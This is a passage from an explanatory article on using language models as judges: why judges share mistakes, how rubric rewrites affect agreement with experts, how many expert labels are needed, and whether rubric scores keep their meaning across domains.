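The paper's best example of a shared mistake is an investor pitch from an after-school tutoring company in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Song and colleagues then made each judge write down relevant knowledge and possible biases before drafting its rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The scores now differed widely, but two of them reflected a serious problem with the pitch.

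This procedure lowered average agreement from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 on the other. Song and colleagues had no human grades, so they can't say whether the new scores were more accurate overall.

They also found that judges agreed less about better models. They suggest that superficial features are enough to identify bad writing but not to rank good writing. However, correlations also fall when answers are all of similar quality. The weakest of the 32 models, with an average score of 1.2, also had some of the lowest agreement.

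### Rewriting criteria until judges agree

If unclear criteria cause disagreement, clarifying them should bring judges closer to people as well as to one another. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this on news summaries, medical answers from HealthBench and chatbot dialogue:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split the rubrics for summaries and dialogue into short clauses. With HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which it left whole, this made 75.
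2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) gave a verdict on each clause for a development sample.
3. For each quality that the rubrics measured, Han and Kim selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to a maximum of five and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing answers that had split the judges and the judges' reasons.

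As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way, 23 in each version. The control was needed because Huynh and colleagues found that adding examples or context to a rubric can raise agreement whether or not the original wording was contested. Han and Kim used human labels only to evaluate the results, and they fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests to the judges. They would count a rise in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

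The table gives the changes after rewriting the contested clauses, with 95% intervals:

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
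| Dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the summaries, the judges agreed with one another more, and the control shows that this increase came from choosing the contested clauses. Their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical answers and dialogue, the rise in alpha did not meet the preset standard. The apparent loss of agreement with physicians was not significant after adjusting for the nine comparisons. The medical test was also weak, because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the cases.

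Han and Kim suggest that the editor could not have known how the human experts had interpreted an unclear clause. If the experts took "is persuasive" to mean persuasive to the town council and the editor decides it means persuasive to the general public, the judges will agree more with one another but less with the experts. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

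On all three datasets, the judges matched people slightly less well after rewrites of the contested clauses than after the control rewrites, although the interval for each difference included zero. Chen and colleagues' filter, which drops contested criteria, brought judges closer to lawyers, so removing a criterion may have a different effect from rewriting it.

The new wording may have helped individual judges a little on summaries, even though it didn't help the panel. Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of the five judges, and an average works best when the judges' errors differ. If alpha stands in for the correlation between judges, its rise from 0.577 to 0.646 reduced the effective number of judges from 1.51 to 1.40. By the square-root formula, each judge would have had to match the experts about 4% better for the average to match them as well as before.

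In a preliminary check, two graders agreed on the wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it asks no follow-up questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the criterion as met after correctly explaining that the answer should fail.

### Judges that prefer AI writing

A preference that judges share could be especially damaging when they compare AI writing with human writing. In a September 2026 study of this problem, researchers at Meta removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. According to the technology site Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), judges preferred the AI version in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote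 task-specific criteria for the judge to apply, the AI version scored higher every time.

The researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher, and trained a model against the new rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, presents this kind of training as a way to improve how AI agents communicate with people.

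The method assumes that the experts' sections were better. That is likely on average, but some published introductions are bad. The human evidence doesn't test the assumption, because all 38 blind judgments compared the trained model's sections with those of its untrained version, not with an expert's. The trained model won 35 of these comparisons. The researchers made 18 of the judgments, on sections of their own papers.

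In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared literature reviews written by humans and AI, and ranked the human ones first. But a Qwen model used as a judge gave the human reviews an Elo score (a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. The same judge's assessments of whether a review covered the expected papers correlated moderately with experts' assessments (0.55).

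*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. Two judge models rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 and by 6.67 to 4.36. The expert ratings did not support that conclusion. The second judge's agreement would have looked like independent confirmation, but the two may only have shared a bias toward AI writing.

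### Approving a grade and giving one

Even a comparison with people can make a judge look better than it is, most easily when people see the judge's grade and are asked whether it is reasonable.

Suppose a teacher reviews a judge's grades for 100 bus essays. The teacher would accept only one grade for 40 of the essays, and finds two neighbouring grades equally reasonable for each of the other 60. The judge gives an acceptable grade to 36 of the first group and 58 of the second, so the teacher approves 94% of its grades. If the teacher instead graded the essays without seeing the judge's grades, and chose at random when two grades seemed equally reasonable, the two would match on the same 36 essays in the first group but only about 29 of the 58 in the second, or about 65 in total.

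Both figures are correct. The approval rate measures how often the judge's grade is defensible, while independent grading measures how often the teacher would have given the same grade. But approval also depends on how lenient the reviewer is, and seeing the judge's grade may sway a reviewer who is unsure. The evaluator can check for this by secretly moving some grades up or down one level. The teacher in the example would approve only about 30% of the altered grades, whereas a reviewer who approved 85% of them would not be much of a check on the judge.

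PRBench showed a similar contrast for criteria: experts accepted nearly all of them but often disagreed when grading with them.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) compared people's choices between pairs of research proposals with judges' choices. A judge of likely impact agreed with the people in 46 of 60 cases (77%), where guessing would give 50%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 65% to 86%.

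Comparing a judge with the average of several people can also make it look better than it is relative to a single person, because averaging removes some of the noise in human grades. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges' grades for following the task had a correlation of 0.418 with one person's grades and 0.519 with the average of three people's. The correlation between two people was 0.474, so the judges appeared to beat the human level only when compared with the average. When the researchers compared both judges and people with the same two-person average, the typical judge again fell below the human level.

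### How many expert labels to collect

Agreement between judges is most useful when the criteria are checkable or the models being compared differ greatly in quality. Disagreement is useful in more cases, as a sign that an answer needs a human grader. To find out whether agreement indicates correct grades in other cases, an evaluator needs expert grades for a random sample of answers. The sample must include answers on which the judges were unanimous, since they may all have made the same mistake.

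At least two experts should grade each answer without seeing the judges' grades or each other's. *Into the Unknown* (2026) has a good design for research papers, in which each scientist assesses three AI-written follow-ups to their own paper, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. The rubrics exist before these assessments, so the researchers can test whether the rubrics reproduce the scientists' judgments.

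The evaluator can then measure how often the judges match expert A, and how often expert B matches expert A on the same answers. Suppose B matches A on 80% of answers and the judges match A on 70%, with only B matching on 20% and only the judges matching on 10%. The evaluator would need about 230 answers for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 answers, the chance would be below 50%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized at a similar sample size, about 200 items.

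Finding rare mistakes that graders share takes many expert labels. If experts check 100 unanimous verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The answers should also cover many topics. Han and Kim had expert scores for 320 summaries on four qualities, but the summaries came from only 20 articles, and the interval for agreement with experts was nearly 0.06 wide.

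If the two experts seldom agree, the judges may agree with expert A as often as expert B does. That would make the judges a reasonable substitute for another expert, but it wouldn't show that any of them had given the right grade.

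## Whether a rubric keeps its meaning in another domain

Expert labels for bus essays show how well a judge grades bus essays. An evaluator who uses the same rubric and judge for photo programs and nap experiments is assuming that three more things carry over:

- the meaning of the words: "complete" might mean moving every photo in a program, but answering the main objection in an essay
- the grader's skill: someone who notices a missing cost in an essay may not notice a missing comparison group in an experiment
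- the scale of the scores: graders who understand the rubric and know the subject may still set a higher bar for "partial" in one domain than in another

Judges can grade differently even when a rubric's wording stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept each level's description, then converted the judges' grades back to the original numbering. If judges went only by the descriptions, reversing the numbers would change no more grades than grading the same answers twice. In 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, grades from the original and reversed rubrics never agreed more closely than grades from two ordinary passes, and the reversal affected every judge to some degree.

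### Equal grades for equal quality

A rubric has measurement invariance across domains if answers of equal quality have the same chance of receiving each grade, whichever domain they come from. When a single criterion or test question fails this condition, psychologists call it differential item functioning.

In the item response formula that Chen and colleagues use to choose criteria, a criterion is invariant if its discrimination and difficulty are the same in every domain. Suppose "explains its reasoning" has a discrimination of 1 everywhere, but a difficulty of 0 for essays and 1 for programs, because programmers expect more detailed comments. An essay of quality 0.5 would then meet the criterion 62% of the time, and a program of the same quality 38%.

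Differential item functioning is common even in benchmarks with an answer key. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their versions in other languages, after correcting for general differences between the languages. Relative to the rest, 48.3% of the tested questions on MGSM (school mathematics) and 31.8% on MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) were significantly easier or harder than in English. Across both benchmarks, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in one language would, on average, have a chance about 22 percentage points higher or lower in the other. Estimation error accounts for some of this average, because errors in either direction increase it. Differences between graders can't explain the result, but they would also affect essays scored with a rubric.

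Each question in the language study had a counterpart in English, but a bus essay and a photo program don't correspond in that way. Having the same model write both doesn't make their scores comparable, because the model may really be better at programs. If we add 1 to its ability at essays and 1 to the difficulty of every essay criterion, the difference between ability and difficulty stays the same, and so does the chance of every grade. A low essay score could therefore mean a weak writer or a strict rubric, and grading more essays wouldn't show which.

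### Three kinds of "partial"

In the five-category scheme, "partial" covers a photo program that skips undated photos, a bus essay that never mentions the cost, and a nap experiment that never tests memory for names. A programmer might fix the program in ten minutes, and a writer might fix the essay in half an hour. The experiment needs a new test and probably a pilot study, and if nobody notices the problem before the experiment runs, the researchers will collect data that can't answer their question.

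Now suppose a model writes 100 programs and 100 essays, with 1 point for "correct", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for "wrong":

| | Correct | Partial | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo programs | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Bus essays | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0.55 |
| The same essays, graded more generously | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.70 |

The model scores 0.70 on programs and 0.55 on essays, but it would no longer look better at programs if the essay graders counted 30 of the "partial" essays as correct. Without examples that fix the standard in both domains, we can't tell whether the higher score reflects better performance.

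Ranking models requires less than this. Suppose Model A scores 0.70 on programs and 0.55 on essays, for an average of 0.625, and Model B scores 0.60 and 0.64, for an average of 0.62. If stricter essay graders took 0.1 off both models' essay scores, A would still lead. But if they spread their scores more widely, so that B's lead on essays grew from 0.09 to 0.18, B would win overall. Shifting every score in a domain by the same amount doesn't change which model has the higher average, but stretching the gaps between scores can. Both kinds of difference are a problem for any prior that an evaluator carries from one domain to another.

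### One rubric or one judge in several domains

Hariri and colleagues tried their twelve category schemes only on competition mathematics, but other researchers have used a single rubric in several domains. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a general rubric from 70 pairs of answers. A language model proposed criteria that explained why people preferred one answer in each pair, an algorithm kept a varied set of about 60, and the researchers grouped these under five headings. The rubric raised the score of a small judge model, Qwen3-8B, from about 74.4% to 80.91% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether judges can pick the best answer to a prompt. A specialised model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%.

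Roy and colleagues tested Auto-Rubric, a method whose criteria came from general conversation, on four benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, code and safety. The results are good evidence that general criteria can help a judge in domains they didn't come from. But the judge only had to choose between answers to the same prompt, so the test can't show whether a score for code means the same as a score for chat. The method may also be less general than it looks, because few of its criteria applied to a typical request in one of the researchers' datasets.

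A trained rubric writer can also help more in some domains than in others. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for a small judge and compared them with rubrics that the model wrote without this training. These are the judge's accuracies on two benchmarks (in %):

| Benchmark and domain | Untrained rubric writer | Trained rubric writer |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench: coding | 42.9 | 61.9 |
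| JudgeBench: knowledge | 34.4 | 45.5 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 38.1 | 54.0 |
| RewardBench 2: factual accuracy | 27.8 | 37.2 |

The training improved mathematics scores by 16 points on RewardBench 2, although on JudgeBench it appeared to work for code and fail for mathematics. The choice of questions within a domain may matter as much as the domain. The JudgeBench coding set is also small, with only 42 pairs, and the whole gain there comes from eight of them.

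Rubrics can work for code. The judge in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sees both the source code and screenshots of the running program. Adding a rubric brought its scores closer to people's and made different judge models agree more with one another. The ranking of the models that wrote the programs barely changed with the judge's settings (Kendall's tau of at least 0.93). However, the rubric was adapted to the domain, with headings such as visual quality that would mean little for an essay, so these results don't show that a general rubric would have done as well.

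Testing a judge in one domain can also miss a problem in another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran the same evaluation on 200 prompts in each of four domains: medicine, dialogue, science and writing. In science, two readings from the same judge diverged on the same prompts and model versions.

### Judges that write down what they know

When Song and colleagues made three judges write down relevant knowledge before drafting their own rubrics, agreement between the judges fell overall. By domain, though, the correlation between judges rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and fell by 0.06 in literature. (The abstract of the paper gives the two rises as 22% and 27%, but they are changes in a correlation.)

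Song and colleagues think this happens because teachers and academics have professional standards, so judges that recall those standards will apply the same criteria. Literature has no such standards, so a judge with more knowledge of Gothic horror may reward dread while another rewards ambiguity. If they are right, a general rubric hides real differences of taste in literature and leaves out useful knowledge in education.

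The judges may also have agreed more in education because they recalled the same textbook conventions, without becoming more accurate. In literature, they may have disagreed only because they wrote different criteria. Without human grades, we can't choose between these explanations.

The domain differences may also be partly luck. There were only 12 to 19 tasks per domain, and with 16 tasks, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.17. Splitting the results by language gives an even odder pattern:

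| Model that wrote the answers | Change in agreement, English | Change in agreement, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.19 | +0.10 |

Song and colleagues suggest that models apply knowledge better in the main language of their training. That explanation doesn't seem to fit, because the same three judges recalled the knowledge in every case, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote the answers.

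The domain figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. At the same temperature, agreement over all tasks fell by 0.18 on average, three times the fall in literature, and the paper places finance and politics between literature and the two domains that rose. This may be because a correlation over all tasks also depends on how judges compare domains. Three judges could agree more about which lesson plan is best and which story is best, but disagree more about whether the lesson plans are better than the stories. Scores would then not be comparable across domains, though the paper doesn't test for this.

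Individual cases don't always follow the pattern either. Patent documents have strict conventions, but after writing down their knowledge, the judges gave one patent disclosure scores of 10.0, 6.4 and 3.2. GPT-5.1, which detected that the document misused a concept from cryptography, gave the lowest score. The same judges gave an advertisement for redwood furniture 8.28, 8.35 and 8.40.

### Different scoring rules for different tasks

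Chen and colleagues also tried to adapt the scoring to the task. A language model first sorts each request into one of four types, and the type determines the rule:

| Type of task | Scoring rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from evidence | every criterion counts equally |
| Supporting a decision | criteria about usable advice count five times |
| High risk | moderate violations cost 0.3 and critical ones 0.5 |
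| Creative | criteria about creativity count three times |

The label can change the score a lot. Suppose the bus essay is graded on four criteria, and it meets the one about creativity and two others but fails the one about usable advice. It scores (3 + 2)/6 = 0.83 as a creative task and (1 + 2)/8 = 0.38 as decision support. If every criterion counts equally, it scores 0.75.

To test whether the labels mattered, Chen and colleagues changed some at random and measured the gap between the best and worst systems on financial questions. The gap was 94.86 percentage points with the original labels and stayed the same with 10% wrong, then fell to 86.97 with 20% wrong and 83.95 with 30% wrong.

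The paper calls the labels "causally useful" on this basis. They certainly affect the scores, but a wide gap is not evidence that the scores are right. A rule that rewarded length could produce a wide gap between a system that writes long reports and one that writes short ones. The gap also depends on only two systems, the best and the worst, which scored 95.3% and 0.5% in the main results. The other 13 scored between 27% and 71%.

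A comparison with a human ranking of the financial systems is more informative, and it showed no advantage for the adapted rules. The adapted and uniform scores both had a rank correlation of 0.8833 with the human ranking. That figure and its p-value imply that the ranking covered only nine systems, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement. The two methods also ranked systems almost identically in finance (0.97), healthcare (0.94) and general writing (1.00). The uniform rule seems good enough for ranking systems that differ this much. Nobody has shown which rule is better for close comparisons or for scoring single answers.

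The same gap in scores can mean different things in different domains. In the legal results on JudgmentBench, the three deliberately different levels of quality had average scores of 0.574, 0.583 and 0.612. The top and bottom levels differ by about four points, which is less than the gap between the second and third systems in finance.

### Harsh on grammar

A judge's standard can shift from one criterion to the next, even on the same essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compared judges with people on three collections of essays. These are the results for the best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with whichever prompt worked better on each collection:

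| Writers | Quality graded | Scale | Weighted kappa | Judge's average grade minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American school pupils | overall | 1–6 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Learners of English, first collection | cohesion | 1–5 | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| | grammar | 1–5 | 0.20 | −1.04 |
| Learners of English, second collection | content | 1–5 | 0.39 | +0.18 |
| | language | 1–5 | 0.46 | −0.50 |

The judge's overall grades agreed fairly well with people's, but it marked grammar a full point too low. Those two results come from different writers. The cohesion and grammar grades come from the same essays, and on those the judge was about nine times as harsh on grammar as on cohesion. The researchers suggest that people forgive errors when the message is clear. The judge may also have applied a standard meant for native speakers, because the prompt didn't mention that the writers were learning English.

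This matters for comparisons between domains because rubrics weight language differently. If grammar counts for half of the grade in a language course and a tenth in a science course, the same judge will lower grades by about half a point in the language course and a tenth of a point in the science course.

The bias should be fairly easy to correct, since nearly all of the judge's error on grammar was in the same direction. In the first collection of learners' essays, five essays with human grades were usually enough to detect a bias. That number is probably too low, because the researchers kept adding essays until the result was significant, and intervals from five essays tend to be too narrow. Estimating the size of the bias takes more essays. If the gaps between the judge's grades and people's grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average gap has a standard error of 0.27 with five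 essays and 0.08 with 50.

Corrections for a judge's severity may not carry over to new material. Sunkavalli found that judges' severity relative to human graders shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between Brazilian exam essays and American school essays. The shift was significant for 5 of 11 judges. The two collections differ in language, genre and scale, so any of these could be responsible. But severity shifted almost as much (−0.79 to +0.41) on the same Brazilian essays when judges were asked for one overall grade instead of five separate ones.

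### Partial remedies

An evaluator can combine a general core, such as fluency and completeness, with extra criteria for each task, as *R²-Write* does (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The two parts should have separate scores, because the core's share of a combined total can vary between tasks. If the core is worth 4 points and the extra criteria are worth 6 for the photo program and 16 for the nap experiment, the core makes up 40% of the first total and 20% of the second. The extra criteria also require expert time again, and a core criterion such as "is complete" can still be harder to meet in one domain than in another.

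Anchor answers, which are examples with agreed grades that every grader sees before starting, address that problem more directly. An evaluator could define "partial" as work that a competent person would need between ten minutes and two hours to repair, then choose examples from each domain that fit. Under that definition, the photo program and the bus essay would remain partial, but the nap experiment would become wrong. Experts in different fields would have to agree on the definition, which could take longer than writing the rubric.

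Liu and colleagues choose training tasks using an anchor that takes less work. They score a reference answer and the model's answer to each request with the same rubric, subtract the model's score from the reference's, and keep the requests with the largest differences. Subtraction removes any strictness that affects both answers equally. But it doesn't make a difference of 0.1 equally important in every domain, and it relies on the references being equally good.

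Calibrating judges with expert-graded examples helps, but the benefit soon levels off. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges had a typical error of 191 points out of 1,000. Adjusting each judge's average with 10 human-graded essays reduced the error to 167, and 100 essays reduced it only to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before adjustment. After adjustment with 100 human-graded essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is still far too many for an exam.

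Subtracting one number from every score can't correct a judge whose strictness depends on the quality of the work. In two of the four American collections, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays, and in another the typical judge was harsher on worse ones. A calibration set should therefore include good, middling and bad answers from each domain, and the evaluator needs to recalibrate when the judge model changes.

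Training a judge on expert labels doesn't guarantee that it will agree with experts either. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human grades for health advice in Indian languages. The models learned to use the whole scale. Their scores were about a third as spread out as the human scores before training, and slightly more spread out than the human scores afterwards. But they learned little about which answers deserved which grade, and their correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

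The safest option is to report each domain separately. Bean and colleagues recommend this for anything with several components, including 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed, though they accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate. Separate scores are less precise. For example, dividing 300 tasks equally among three domains makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide. Separate scores also don't give a buyer one number to compare, but a single number can hide differences between models even within one benchmark. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions and found that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions. Part of a model's score came from doing better on questions with particular correct answers. For instance, a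 model that leans towards "yes" does better on questions where "yes" is correct.

### An experiment with repair times

To test whether a rubric keeps its meaning, an evaluator needs answers from different domains that are equally good by some standard outside the rubric. One such standard could be how long an expert takes to fix an answer. Experts would fix programs, essays and experiment plans until they would use them themselves, and record the time each took. Other graders would then score the original answers without seeing the times, using a general rubric, a task-specific one and a mixture of the two.

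If the general rubric keeps its meaning across domains, answers that need an hour of repair should get about the same grade in each one. If essays get lower grades than programs with the same repair time, the scores aren't comparable. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.35 among answers with similar repair times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in average score between two domains, a study would need about 190 answers from each, with every answer from a different task.

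The graders should include some people qualified in two of the domains, such as scientists who also write software. If these graders give equally flawed programs and plans the same grade while specialists don't, the specialists are applying different standards. If these graders also give them different grades, the wording probably means different things in the two domains. Giving anchor answers to a random half of the graders would show whether anchors solve the problem.

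The judge models' skill needs a separate test. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests a trained essay grader on rubrics that were not in its training data. An evaluator could leave out a whole domain in the same way, by training or calibrating a judge on programs and essays and then measuring how closely its scores for experiments match experts' scores, compared with those of a judge calibrated on experiments from the start.

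Repair time is arguably only one measure of quality. A dull essay might need no repairs and still persuade nobody, and an hour of a statistician's time may cost more than an hour of a writer's. The evaluator could repeat the analysis with another standard, such as whether a client would pay for the answer. If equal scores reflect equal quality across domains under one standard but not the other, the general rubric's scores are comparable only for people who care about the first standard.
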